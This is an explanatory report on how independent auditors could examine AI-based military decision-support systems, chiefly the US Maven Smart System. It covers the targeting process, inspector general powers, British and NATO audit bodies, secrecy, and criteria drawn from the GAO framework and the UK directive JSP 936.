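# Independent auditing of AI-based military decision-support systems

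## What military decision-support systems do and what an audit of them asks

A military decision-support system is software whose outputs inform a human decision but do not carry it out. Armed forces use such systems to detect objects in drone and satellite imagery, to merge intelligence from many sources on one map, and to propose what to strike and with which weapon. An officer then accepts, changes or rejects the proposal. In an audit, someone not responsible for the system systematically examines evidence about it against stated criteria and reports the findings. Decision support is hard to audit because when an officer approves a wrong detection, the file may record an officer's decision rather than a software error. Most public evidence on these systems comes from the United States, and some comes from Britain and Germany. The US Department of Defense has also used the name Department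 of War since September 2025.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Military decision-support software predates the current interest in AI. Air defence crews have used it for decades to spot objects in the sky, and planners have used it to calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, 2024). These older tools follow rules that a programmer wrote, and the same input gives the same output. Newer systems contain models trained on large amounts of data, and the path from input to output is often hard to follow. A tester can check a range formula by hand, but can only establish an object detector's reliability over new terrain by measuring it.

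Nadibaidze and colleagues sort the systems into three types by main function, and note that many belong to more than one. Descriptive systems collect and present data about past events, for example by mapping vehicle sightings. Predictive systems use patterns in past data to estimate probabilities, such as the probability that a person belongs to an armed group, given their contacts. Prescriptive systems recommend a course of action.

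How an auditor can recognise an error depends on whether the output is a description, a prediction or a recommendation. A description is wrong if it does not match what was there. An auditor has to compare a prediction with a later outcome, which a strike may make impossible to observe. A recommendation is harder still to assess, because its merit depends on how the rejected options would have turned out.

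An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. With decision support, a person stands between the output and the weapon, though that person may have little left to do. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* draws on conversations with Palantir, the American data company behind the Pentagon's main system. It reports that parts of the company's software can run automatically to the point where an operator approves a target and the system completes the link from sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier gave the approval on a phone or tablet. This still counts as decision support, but it differs from an autonomous weapon only in what the operator knows and does before approving a target. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that having a human "in the loop" does not guarantee any particular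 quality of judgement. They are also wary of the word "support" because it presumes a benefit.

### One target, from detection to assessment

Targeting follows much the same outline everywhere, though armed forces name the steps differently and staff often work on several at once. It can take minutes for an urgent target and weeks for a planned one. An imaginary lorry carrying a missile launcher can illustrate the process.

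A drone films the lorry on a road. A computer-vision model, trained to recognise objects in images, detects the vehicle and draws a box around it on an analyst's screen. Analysts then work out what the lorry is and whose it is by comparing the video with radar, intercepted communications and earlier sightings. Software puts these sources on one map and suggests a label, which an analyst confirms or corrects. Staff then nominate the lorry as a target, giving reasons and a priority. Software can turn a detection into a target file in a few clicks and help rank the files.

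Before anyone approves a strike, staff estimate the collateral damage, meaning the civilians and buildings a given weapon would harm at that place and hour. Software calculates the weapon's effects and marks no-strike areas on the map. If the entry for the house beside the road is out of date, the result will be wrong, however precise the model is. A legal adviser considers whether the lorry is a military objective, whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and what precautions the attackers must take. Nadibaidze and colleagues write that decision-makers can also use AI to assess whether a target is lawful. The commander with the necessary authority then approves or refuses the strike, often with a ranked list of available aircraft or missiles to hand.

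After the strike, staff study new imagery to judge whether it destroyed the lorry, whom else it harmed and whether to strike again. The software can supply this imagery too, sometimes from the same sensors that found the target. This check can miss a mistaken identification, because pictures of a burning lorry confirm that the weapon hit a lorry but give little evidence of whether the lorry carried a launcher.

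Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence staff do roughly 85 to 90 per cent of targeting work. Much of the software's influence therefore occurs before the commander sees the target, and an auditor who examines only the commander's approval will miss most of that influence.

### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is the US military's principal platform of this kind and is unusually well documented. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Department of Defense started in 2017 to find and track objects in surveillance video that analysts had no time to watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir then became the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is the fullest public description and draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents.

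Maven shows the battlefield on a map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which directs US forces in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. A user can select a vehicle that a computer-vision model has flagged, compare the aircraft able to strike it by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Department's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated this sequence in public in March 2026. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) quotes him describing it as "all from one system". Maven's other functions include planning and helping users decide which intelligence the United States may share with allies.

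The number of Maven Smart System users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, after a war with Iran in which US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to officials quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). All US combatant commands now use the system. In October the Marine Corps told its units at every level to give authorised personnel their own accounts (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). The system's uses are also spreading to logistics, readiness, supply chains and budgeting, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. This work is remote from any single strike, but decisions about where to send munitions limit a commander's later choices.

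Maven also contains large language models, in a layer that Palantir calls its Artificial Intelligence Platform. Users can ask questions about documents they have uploaded, set up assistants with access to a command's information, and build new functions without writing code. A former technology chief of the programme said that the models can also find patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an adversary's intent.

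Until 2026 the language model in Maven was Anthropic's Claude. The Department then fell out with Anthropic, which wanted to keep contractual limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In September, Under Secretary of Defense Emil Michael said Maven had moved to other models "months ago", according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the Department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that the users who build applications choose the model. Two officers who used Maven on the same day may therefore have relied on different models.

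Official descriptions differ on who owns Maven. The Marine Corps message describes it as government-owned and contractor-operated. Stanley, in the March demonstration, called it Palantir's "software-as-a-service product", which suggests that the government pays for access to something a company owns. The Marine Corps states that the data and interfaces belong to the Department, so the two descriptions may be true of different parts of the system. An auditor would have to establish early who owns each part, because ownership affects who can hand over the models, logs and test results.

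Officials' statements about the older systems leave a similar gap. Stanley told a conference that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" of them, and on another occasion put the number at eight or nine. Neither CSIS nor Defense One names them, though CSIS says analysts had to consult separate terminals and sometimes carried printouts from one to another. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that staff spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. His figures are a recollection, not a measurement, but they are a reminder that the legacy system included people and procedures.

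### Why "AI" is too broad a name for the thing audited

A platform with this many functions cannot pass or fail an audit as a whole. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers and policy-makers should state exactly which system they mean, because military "AI" covers intelligence processing, target recommendation, control of drone swarms, logistics and office work, and a criticism that is right about one may be wrong about another. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives a practical reason for being specific: flexible systems without well-defined uses can confuse their operators and invite misuse.

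Describing a system by its function alone is not quite enough, however. Wood and colleagues leave out the circumstances of use for reasons of length, but they accept that these usually matter more than function to whether a use is permissible. A workable description for an auditor would be "the model that detects vehicles in drone video, as Central Command's targeting staff use it". The same model in a training exercise would need a separate entry.

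A system's intended role also matters, and it can change. In *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), a former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that a platform for sharing a picture of the battlefield and a platform for commanding forces are "two fundamentally different things", and wondered which one Maven was becoming.

### Audit, testing, legal review and assurance

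Defence ministries already do a good deal of checking, and an audit should not repeat it.

| Activity | What it settles | Who usually does it | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test and evaluation | How the system behaves under stated conditions, and whether that satisfies the requirement | Test organisations, often with the programme office | Data and a judgement |
| Legal review | Whether the law permits a weapon, a method or a particular strike | Government and military lawyers | A legal opinion |
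| Audit | Whether the evidence shows that the system meets stated criteria | Someone with no responsibility for the system | A report with findings |
| Assurance | Whether confidence in the system is justified | All of these people, and those who monitor it in use | Often an assurance case: a claim, its evidence and the argument that connects them |

If testers report how many vehicles a detector found in desert footage, the auditor asks whether the command uses the detector in deserts, who decided the result was good enough, and whether anyone told the operators about the vehicles it missed. The auditor does not repeat the test.

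"Legal review" also has two meanings. It can refer to a legal adviser's opinion on a single strike, or to the review of new weapons, means and methods of warfare that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires of its parties. Lawyers disagree about how far the Article 36 duty extends to software that only informs a decision, so an auditor cannot assume that an Article 36 review exists.

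Writers on AI do not all use "audit" in this sense. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) borrows from business accounting and confines audits largely to outcomes after deployment. It uses "assurance" for work that also covers the processes behind those outcomes, continues throughout a system's life and aims to improve the system. The paper soundly treats audit as one major part of assurance, but its narrow definition of audit suits military decision support less well. An auditor who may examine only outcomes cannot find out why an officer trusted a detection, and public auditors have long examined processes as well as results.

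### The three lines model

The three lines model is the usual way to describe who checks whom inside a large organisation. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, last revised it in 2020. In the first line are the people who run an activity and manage its risks from day to day. In the second are specialists who set rules, monitor compliance and challenge the first line. The third is internal audit, which answers to the top of the organisation and neither runs the activity nor writes its rules. External auditors are separate from all three lines.

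For Maven, the first line would be the commands that use it and the programme office that provides it. The second would be test authorities, security officials and those who write AI policy. The Department's inspector general does the work of the third line but has legal powers that an ordinary internal auditor lacks. The Government Accountability Office, which reports to Congress, audits from outside, as the National Audit Office does in Britain and the Bundesrechnungshof in Germany.

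In practice, the same office may both deliver a system and authorise its use. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, a permanent programme with its own budget line. DefenseScoop reports that the order gave the office of the under secretary for research and engineering a leading role in the transition and let it adjust deadlines that might slow delivery to users. That office also became Maven's authorising official, which decides whether a system may operate on the Department's networks. It is therefore responsible for delivering the system and for withholding it if necessary. This may work well, but an auditor should not treat the office's approval as an independent check.

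### Three questions for the auditor

An auditor of a military decision-support system has to find out whether it complies with its rules, how it affects decisions, and whether it is better than what it replaced.

Auditors check whether a system complies with law, ministry policy, contracts and technical requirements. They can establish much of this from documents and test results, provided that someone has turned the rules into standards specific enough that a system could fail them. A system may meet all of these standards and still mislead its users.

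The software's effect on decisions is harder to establish. Officers may accept outputs they should have checked, reject outputs that were right, or stop looking for whatever the software did not flag. Sankar dismisses the idea of "AI picking the targets" and describes targeting as a process, which agrees with what US officials say about who formally decides. But only evidence about actual decisions can show how often an officer would have chosen differently without the software.

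Most public comparisons with older methods concern speed. Sankar says that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. CSIS says that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour or quality of judgement, but offers no measurement of either. Michael compared the new language models with Claude, saying that users liked ChatGPT better and found Grok faster. None of these statements shows whether the 1,000 targets were the right ones, or how the one person's errors compare with those of the 50 planners. To find out, an auditor needs the names of the six, eight or ten older systems and some record of how well their users did with them.

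## Choosing an auditor: independence, access and the right to report

An auditor who wants the names of the systems that Maven replaced needs the authority to require an answer from the Department of Defense. A university researcher without a security clearance is independent of the Department but has no right to see its classified records. A targeting officer can see many of them but would be judging colleagues. Kim and colleagues note that in AI auditing generally, outsiders may lack access to critical data and insiders may have conflicts of interest. This trade-off is worse in defence, where nearly everyone with access works for the ministry or receives money from it.

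### Five tests and six candidates

The first test of an auditor is who appoints and can dismiss them, and who receives their report. The second is who controls their budget. The third is whether they have a legal right of access to records and people. Auditors need both, because they may learn from a log that an officer approved a target within seconds, but only the officer can explain why. The remaining tests are technical skill and freedom to publish.

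Each US military department has its own audit agency under an auditor general. These agencies know their service's units and records well, but Maven serves commands that combine several services, so no single agency can follow a target from detection to strike. The Department's inspector general can do this, and also monitors whether the service auditors follow professional standards and arranges outside reviews of their work.

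Operational testers try a system with typical users under realistic conditions, so they are the best source of new data on how it performs. However, they would be auditing their own work if asked whether the testing was adequate. The Department has also cut the staff of its central test office.

Supreme audit institutions answer to the legislature and usually publish their reports. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has a statutory right to departmental records and can sue for them, but it cannot sue for records of activities that the President designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.

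The Department also pays non-profit research centres, such as the Institute for Defense Analyses, to do classified analysis under long-term agreements. These centres employ statisticians and engineers with security clearances, whom audit offices find hard to recruit, but the sponsor decides what they can see. The vendor's evaluators know the model best and may be able to rerun old versions of it, but they work for the company that sells it, so an auditor should treat their results as evidence to check.

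| Candidate | Reporting line | Budget | Records and people | Technical skill | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service audit agency | Leaders of the service | The service | Good inside the service, weak outside it | Strong on records and controls, uneven on AI | The service decides |
| Inspector general | Defence secretary and Congress | Congress, though the White House can restrict spending | Very wide, but the secretary can block some work | Broad, with few AI specialists | Publishes unclassified reports |
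| Operational testers | Defence secretary and Congress | The Department | Wide for test data | Strong on testing | Public annual report, with much detail classified |
| Supreme audit institution | Legislature | Legislature | Wide for departmental records, weaker for intelligence or company records | Growing | Strong for unclassified work |
| Cleared research centre | The office that commissions the work | The same office | Whatever that office grants | Strong | The sponsor usually reviews the text first |
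| Vendor's evaluators | The company | The company | Full for the model, little on what happened after a strike | Strongest on the model | The company and its customer decide |

None of the six does well on every test. The most workable arrangement is for an inspector general or a supreme audit institution to lead the audit, sign the report and borrow specialists from a research centre. Those specialists should not have helped to build or test the system.

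### What the US inspector general can demand

The President nominates the Department's inspector general and the Senate confirms the appointment. The law bars any member of the armed forces, active or reserve, from the post. The office employs more than 1,750 people and chooses many of its own subjects. For example, a spokesperson told DefenseScoop, in *Watchdogs move to evaluate NGA's Maven integration*, that the inspector general had "self-initiated" the evaluation of the Maven programme at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery.

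The Inspector General Act of 1978 gives the office its right to information, and the Department of Defense instruction *DoD Office of Inspector General Access to Records and Information* (2024) sets out how the right works. The inspector general's staff must have timely access to all records relevant to their duties, whatever their classification or format, if any part of the Department can obtain them. No official, contractor or service member may refuse access on their own authority. The right extends to legally privileged material that the Department holds, including lawyers' working papers. In the case of the imaginary lorry, the staff could read the legal adviser's opinion on the strike, but not an accused soldier's correspondence with defence counsel, because the Department has no access to it either.

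If the inspector general asks a combatant command for its log of Maven detections and the approvals that followed, the inspector general's staff must hold the right clearances. If part of the log belongs to a special access programme, which restricts particularly sensitive information to approved people, they must also file a separate request with the office that controls such programmes. A command that objects on grounds that need the defence secretary's decision must do so in writing within 15 working days, and the inspector general then has another 15 to pass the objection to the secretary. An objection can therefore take six weeks to reach the secretary, and the instruction sets no deadline for the decision. Auditors should ask for logs early, before routine deletion can remove them.

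### The secretary's power to stop an audit

In most US departments the head may not prevent the inspector general from starting or finishing an audit. Defence is an exception. The U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General*, section 408 of title 5, places the inspector general under the secretary's "authority, direction, and control" for any audit, investigation or subpoena that requires access to information about:

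- sensitive operational plans
- intelligence matters
- counterintelligence matters
- criminal investigations by other parts of the Department that relate to national security
- other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security

The secretary may forbid the inspector general to start, continue or complete such work, to see the information or to issue a subpoena, but must first determine that this is necessary to preserve US national security interests. Within 30 days of any use of these powers, the inspector general must send a statement to several congressional committees. The secretary then has another 30 days to send them the reasons.

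Almost any serious audit of a targeting system needs intelligence, operational plans or both, so the exception covers most of the important work. An auditor's questions could expose a source or a planned operation, and somebody must be able to prevent that. But the secretary, who holds that power, also answers for the system's performance and may have ordered its adoption. Congress is the main safeguard, but the law does not require either statement to be public, and the committees may not receive the secretary's reasons until two months after the decision.

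The secretary did not stop the Maven evaluation, and the office has since taken on other work close to targeting. In May 2026 the Office of Inspector General announced an evaluation of how Southern Command, which covers Latin America, selects and strikes targets (DoW OIG, 2026). In September it published a report on the operation against Iran. These cases show that the inspector general can do such work, but they are weak evidence of how much, because an office that expects a refusal may never propose a sensitive audit.

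The inspector general has less power to compel testimony than to obtain records. The office can issue court-enforceable subpoenas to witnesses outside the federal government, but must use other means to obtain testimony from federal employees. It could subpoena a Palantir engineer to testify about Maven, but not a civilian official who had approved Maven's use. In 2025 the inspector general examined Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal to discuss military operations. Hegseth provided a statement, and his spokesman said the statement showed why the exercise was "a sham", according to ABC News.

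Money and staff also affect independence, because a government that forbids no audits can still weaken them by cutting either. The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* found that the average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department had lost more than 19 per cent of its staff since December 2024, though that figure is not specific to defence. Nextgov's *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about continued inspector general independence* (2025) reported that in September 2025 the White House budget office told the inspectors general's joint council, which writes the professional standards for their evaluations, that it would not release the council's funding for fiscal 2026.

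Even so, the office publishes criticism. In May 2026 it issued a 43-page report on how the Department had scaled back its work on preventing civilian harm (The Intercept, 2026). An auditor that can publish such a report on the secretary's own policies has some independence, even though the secretary could have halted parts of the work.

### Britain's parliamentary auditor and NATO's board

The head of Britain's National Audit Office, the Comptroller and Auditor General, is an officer of the House of Commons. Under the *National Audit Act 1983*, the Crown appoints the auditor at the Commons' request, and the prime minister may propose a candidate only with the agreement of the chair of the Committee of Public Accounts. According to the National Audit Office's *The Comptroller and Auditor General's powers* (2016), the auditor alone decides whether, when and how often to examine value for money,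 but must consider the committee's proposals.

Part II of the *National Audit Act 1983* covers examinations of how economically, efficiently and effectively a department has used its resources, and gives ministers no power to stop them. An auditor could use such an examination to compare an AI system with its predecessor, asking what the Ministry of Defence paid for and whether its targeting staff now make fewer mistakes. The Act does not entitle the auditor to question the merits of policy objectives, so the auditor could criticise how the ministry uses AI in targeting, but not its decision to do so.

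The British auditor can see the documents reasonably needed for the work and demand an explanation from anyone who holds or is accountable for them. For a government department, these rights cover only documents that the department or a body it funds holds or controls. The auditor may therefore be unable to see a vendor's internal test results unless the contract gives the ministry rights to them. The right to an explanation also applies only to existing documents, so it is less useful where an officer approved a target on a screen and recorded no reasons.

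An independent auditor may still lack technical skill. In an article written soon after Britain's 2020 dispute over exam grades set by algorithm, the National Audit Office said it had seen few machine-learning systems in its audits. By then it had written a joint guide to auditing them with the audit offices of Norway, the Netherlands, Finland and Germany. According to the article, auditors need to understand the principles of machine learning, common programming languages and cloud services. An audit of targeting software would also need someone who understands how a military command builds a target file.

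NATO's external auditor has a strong reporting line but a limited remit. The International Board of Auditors for NATO has six members, whom the alliance's governing Council appoints for a single four-year term. Their own governments pay them, but they answer only to the Council. The board can examine whether NATO bodies, operations and programmes work effectively, so it could audit a decision-support system that NATO itself bought and ran. If a member state bought a system for its own forces, that state's auditor would ordinarily audit it.

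The board has little capacity for such work. NATO's *IBAN Annual Activity Report 2024* (2025) lists one performance audit and dozens of financial audits for the year, and says 39 per cent of auditor posts were vacant at the end of 2024. The board normally publishes unclassified reports, but only after the Council approves. In 2026 it signed cooperation agreements with several national audit offices, including Germany's, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO audit board strikes landmark deals with key European watchdogs*. Its agreement with Lithuania allows joint audits if both sides consent, which might help where NATO and its members use the same software.

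### How secrecy changes the work

A security clearance lets a person see secrets up to a given level, but only those their work requires. Compartments restrict some secrets further, to people with specific approval. A computer vision specialist without a clearance may wait months to join an audit, so the lead auditor often has to choose from a short list of cleared people, many of whom have worked for the ministry.

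Compartments can also distort findings. Suppose the video of the lorry is secret and an intercepted call that identified its load is in a compartment. An auditor who can see only the video will find a doubtful detection that an analyst accepted, and may wrongly conclude that the analyst trusted the software too much. If the intercept was mistaken, the auditor will miss the real cause of the error. Maven combines many sources, so this problem could affect many targets. At least one member of the team should have access to everything behind the sampled decisions. If nobody has that access, the report should list the cases the team could not judge.

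Classifying a report also keeps it from many of the readers who could correct it. Independent statisticians cannot check the sampling, and another command with the same problem may never see the recommendation. When NATO's auditors and their national counterparts discussed secrecy in May 2026, they compared ways to produce both classified and public versions of a report and considered what specialised parliamentary committees could do. The National Audit Office of Lithuania's *National Audit Office is strengthening its cooperation with NATO auditors* (2026) describes their aim as preventing secrecy from being used to avoid democratic accountability.

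### The classified Maven evaluation

The inspectors general of the Department and of NGA announced their joint evaluation of Maven in September 2024 and finished it on 10 February 2026. The Department's inspector general released no redacted version of the report. The public entry for DoW OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* (DODIG-2026-055) lists one open recommendation, but its text is withheld.

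NGA's inspector general disclosed much more about the same evaluation in its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (NGA OIG, 2026), which contains an unclassified summary of the objective, the main results and the recommendation. The evaluators assessed how effectively NGA had brought Maven into its imagery work and supplied it to the rest of the Department. They found "significant progress", in line with departmental policy, and reported that analysts and combatant commands had begun to use Maven in operations.

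They also found that NGA had no formal process for prioritising, standardising and sustaining Maven's present and future AI capabilities, though they described this as outside the evaluation's scope. They recommended a documented process with milestones, a plan for sustaining the system, and a way for users to submit needs and for NGA to rank and address them. In June 2026 the Department's inspector general opened a *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) to check on this and other open recommendations.

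The summary supports only a narrow conclusion about Maven. NGA took over the programme's imagery functions in December 2022, and the Department's chief digital and AI office took the rest. The evaluation covers only NGA's share of the Maven Smart System, and it predates the March 2026 order that made the wider platform a permanent programme. The public text gives no error rate, no comparison with earlier tools and no finding about how officers used the detections. Outsiders cannot tell whether the classified report does. A minister who cited the evaluation as proof that Maven improves targeting would go well beyond the published evidence.

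The title of a second classified document, DoD OIG's *The DoD Should Standardize Terminology for Targeting* (DODIG-2026-056), is informative on its own. The full title adds that the Department should adopt "other targeting best practices". The public entry lists two recommendations and does not mention AI, but standard terminology matters to an auditor of decision support. If one command counts a target as nominated when software creates a file and another when an officer signs, their figures for speed and error cannot be compared until someone reconciles the definitions. By contrast, NGA's inspector general has classified even the objective of a 2026 alert on the agency's support to targeting.

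### What a public summary could disclose

NGA's summary shows that an inspector general can describe a classified evaluation of a targeting tool in a few unclassified paragraphs. A more useful summary would also let readers judge how strong the evidence was. The risk assessments below are general and would need checking for each system.

| Item | What is public about the Maven evaluation | Likely risk of disclosure |
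|---|---|---|
| Objective and scope | The objective, but not the period or the commands covered | Low if the summary gives the number of commands and does not name them |
| Criteria | A general reference to departmental policies | Low where the policies are already public |
| Method | Nothing | Low for the number of visits, interviews and sampled decisions |
| Limits on access | Nothing | Low if the summary states that a refusal occurred and leaves out the subject |
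| Results | General progress and one gap in process | Low for general findings, high for detailed weaknesses |
| Recommendations | One, with its text, still open in June 2026 | Low for number, subject and status |

The results row is the most difficult. If a summary revealed that the detector often missed lorries under netting, an enemy would use more netting. The enemy would learn little from a statement that auditors had checked 400 decisions, or that they had measured missed vehicles as well as false alarms. An overall error rate falls between these cases. It might help an enemy decide whether deception was worth the effort, but it would also let a parliament check the ministry's claims. If the ministry has already boasted in public about a system's speed or accuracy, it has a weaker case for keeping the auditor's figure secret.

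Security officials can object that an enemy may learn something damaging by combining many details that are harmless on their own. That is a reason to review the summary as a whole before release, and perhaps to round its numbers, but it does not justify withholding the number of interviews in every case.

The ministry usually decides which facts about its own systems are secret, so it can delete findings that are merely embarrassing along with those that are dangerous to disclose. The auditor should therefore write the summary, and the ministry should give a written reason for each deletion. A cleared parliamentary committee should receive both the original and the edited version, so its members can see whether the deletions changed the conclusion.

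## Setting the scope and turning principles into testable criteria

An inspector general with full access to Maven would still have to choose which functions to audit and what would count as a failure. Auditors should make both choices before they collect any evidence. If they set the pass mark after seeing the results, the ministry can fairly object that they chose it to fit their conclusion.

### Choosing systems from an inventory

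Auditors normally start from a list of systems, but defence lists are incomplete. US federal agencies must submit inventories of their AI use cases, but GAO notes that the Department of Defense is exempt. The Department has compiled its own inventory, but the early version that GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) examined left out classified activities, which probably include most targeting software. By February 2026 the Department had counted 378 use cases.

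The UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) advises each defence organisation to identify the AI it uses, develops or plans. The directive covers object detection and decision-support tools, but not common office software if the resulting material carries little risk. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. An officer who summarises an intelligence report with an AI assistant in office software may therefore be using a tool that is missing from the organisation's inventory. Auditors should compare the inventory with contracts, network approvals and user accounts, and ask staff which tools they use during a shift.

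Four factors help to rank the systems on the resulting list:

- **Severity.** A wrong target nomination can kill civilians, while a wrong forecast of spare parts usually causes delay.
- **Number of decisions.** At the pace of the US campaign against Iran, about 340 targets a day, even a small share of errors affects several strikes daily.
- **Time left for human checking.** The planning speed that Palantir's technology chief describes works out at about 14 seconds per strike for one person. Other staff may check the plan later, so the auditor needs to know how many do and how long they have.
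- **Rate of change.** A new model, sensor or theatre of war can make old test results irrelevant.

An enemy can also change how its equipment looks, for example by hiding launchers under netting, so military image recognition needs frequent checks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a guide to holding agencies accountable for AI, suggests that image recognition may need less frequent monitoring than the detection of fraudulent emails, because the appearance of objects changes slowly and fraudsters change their tactics quickly. Military image recognition is closer to the fraud case, because an enemy can adapt quickly too.

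Adding up scores for the four factors can mislead. Suppose an auditor scores each from one to five. A supply forecast might score two for severity, five for decisions, two for time pressure and four for change. A rarely used nomination tool might score five, two, four and two. Both total 13, though only the nomination tool could directly cause an unlawful strike. It is safer to sort by severity first and use the other factors to order systems of similar severity. The auditor can also audit a few lower-ranked systems picked at random, in case the ranking is wrong.

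The ministry's own risk ratings are a poor substitute for this ranking. Under JSP 936, staff rate the risk that remains if the controls are in place and working as intended. A tool that nominates targets may get a modest rating because an officer checks every target. If the officer has too little time to check, the rating is too low, and an auditor who relied on it might never audit the tool. Auditors should rank systems by the risk they would pose if the controls failed, and then audit the controls.

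### What a narrow scope leaves out

An audit that only measures the model's error rate would miss failures in the rest of the system. In the example of the imaginary lorry, three things could go wrong even though the model would pass its test. The detector may correctly find a vehicle while the map beside it still shows a house as empty after a family has moved in. Analysts on a busy night shift may accept the software's label without opening the video. The commander's screen may then show the target as "confirmed" without indicating that the confirmation was a single click.

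Separate reviews can each pass a system while missing the same weakness. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written largely by staff of the US Defense Department's AI office, gives the example of a robot. Security testers look for familiar software flaws, and a safety board checks the reliability of the mechanical parts. Neither examines whether someone could alter the robot's surroundings so that its model misreads them and it moves dangerously. In a targeting system, the equivalent might be a decoy that fools both the detector and the analyst who checks its output.

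GAO separates the performance of components from the performance of the whole system. British guidance for suppliers has moved in the same direction, and the law firm Burges Salmon advises companies that the Ministry of Defence wants evidence about systems as well as models. In a paragraph reproduced in AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)* (2024), JSP 936 recommends that when AI advises an operator, the project should identify the operator's other sources of information. If the operator has none, the AI's advice largely determines the decision.

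A scope statement for the lorry's case should name:

- the nomination tool and its model versions
- the command and the staff who use it
- the imagery, intercepts, maps and no-strike lists that feed it
- everyone who handles a nomination up to the commander's approval
- the dates covered, and anything the auditor has left out

### Where the criteria come from

The law of armed conflict imposes duties that a ministry cannot waive. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but the Department of Defense's law of war manual also requires feasible precautions. What is "feasible" depends on the circumstances, so an auditor has no numerical threshold to apply. The auditor can still check whether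 a command specified how staff should verify a target and whether staff followed that procedure, but should leave it to lawyers to judge whether a particular strike was unlawful.

Targeting doctrine sets out the steps, the people responsible for each, the contents of a target file and the level of commander who may approve a strike. However, doctrine written with human analysts in mind may leave gaps. For example, if it requires an analyst to confirm an identification, the auditor has to ask the command what counts as confirmation when the software has already suggested that identification.

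JSP 936 is the most detailed British source. It makes the level of approval depend on the risk rating. The Second Permanent Under-Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior officials, approves critical and severe risks, though in exceptional cases ministers do. Major risks go to a defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves large investments. The service or other organisation concerned can approve moderate and minor risks. Its senior officer for responsible AI must ensure that suitable assurance is in place. Each major organisation has now filled that post, according to UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*.

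The directive also requires several documents that an auditor can request:

- evidence for decisions about ethical risk
- a definition of the conditions in which the system has performed acceptably
- a record of each model's assumptions, known errors and weaknesses
- an annual statement of ethical assurance from each major organisation, with auditable evidence behind it

The directive uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended ones. Staff must monitor the performance of AI in use. When AI supports an important or risky decision, an expert should make additional checks of its output. When AI replaces an older method, the project must consider whether the existing performance targets remain acceptable. An auditor could therefore fault a project that ignored the old targets, but would have a weaker case against one that considered them and accepted worse performance. The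 ministry also describes the directive as an "aiming point" and expects organisations that cannot yet comply to plan how they will.

Two gaps make the British criteria harder to apply. First, project leaders must report "medium or high risk" systems to the responsible-AI officer, but the approval scale doesn't use those terms, so the auditor has to find out which ratings the ministry means. Second, the toolkit for rating risk is in Part 2, which is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for an AI ethics tool developed with the ministry's research laboratory. Outsiders therefore cannot fully check why a system was rated below critical, although they can see who must approve a critical one.

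The GAO framework is closer to an auditor's working papers. It has four parts, and Harris (2025), in *Veterans Affairs*, counts the practices in each:

| Part | Practices | Example of what an auditor would check |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 9 | Whether the AI does the job better than the agency's conventional approach |
| Data | 8 | Where the training data came from and whether it is reliable |
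| Performance | 9 | Whether people receive accurate information that they can interpret, and have a manageable workload |
| Monitoring | 5 | Whether the agency has set limits on acceptable drift, meaning change in the data or the model's results |

Each practice comes with questions to ask, documents to collect and people to interview. GAO has used the framework to audit Department of Homeland Security software that detects personal information. The Department had fully implemented four of 11 practices and partly implemented five, according to OrangeSlices AI's *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity*. It had not implemented the other two, which concerned the sources and the reliability of its data. These are specific gaps that officials can correct.

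However, many of the practices test whether a process exists, so a command could satisfy them with complete documentation of a detector that performs poorly. The agency also sets its own limits on drift, so an auditor must check that they are not so wide that the system could never exceed them.

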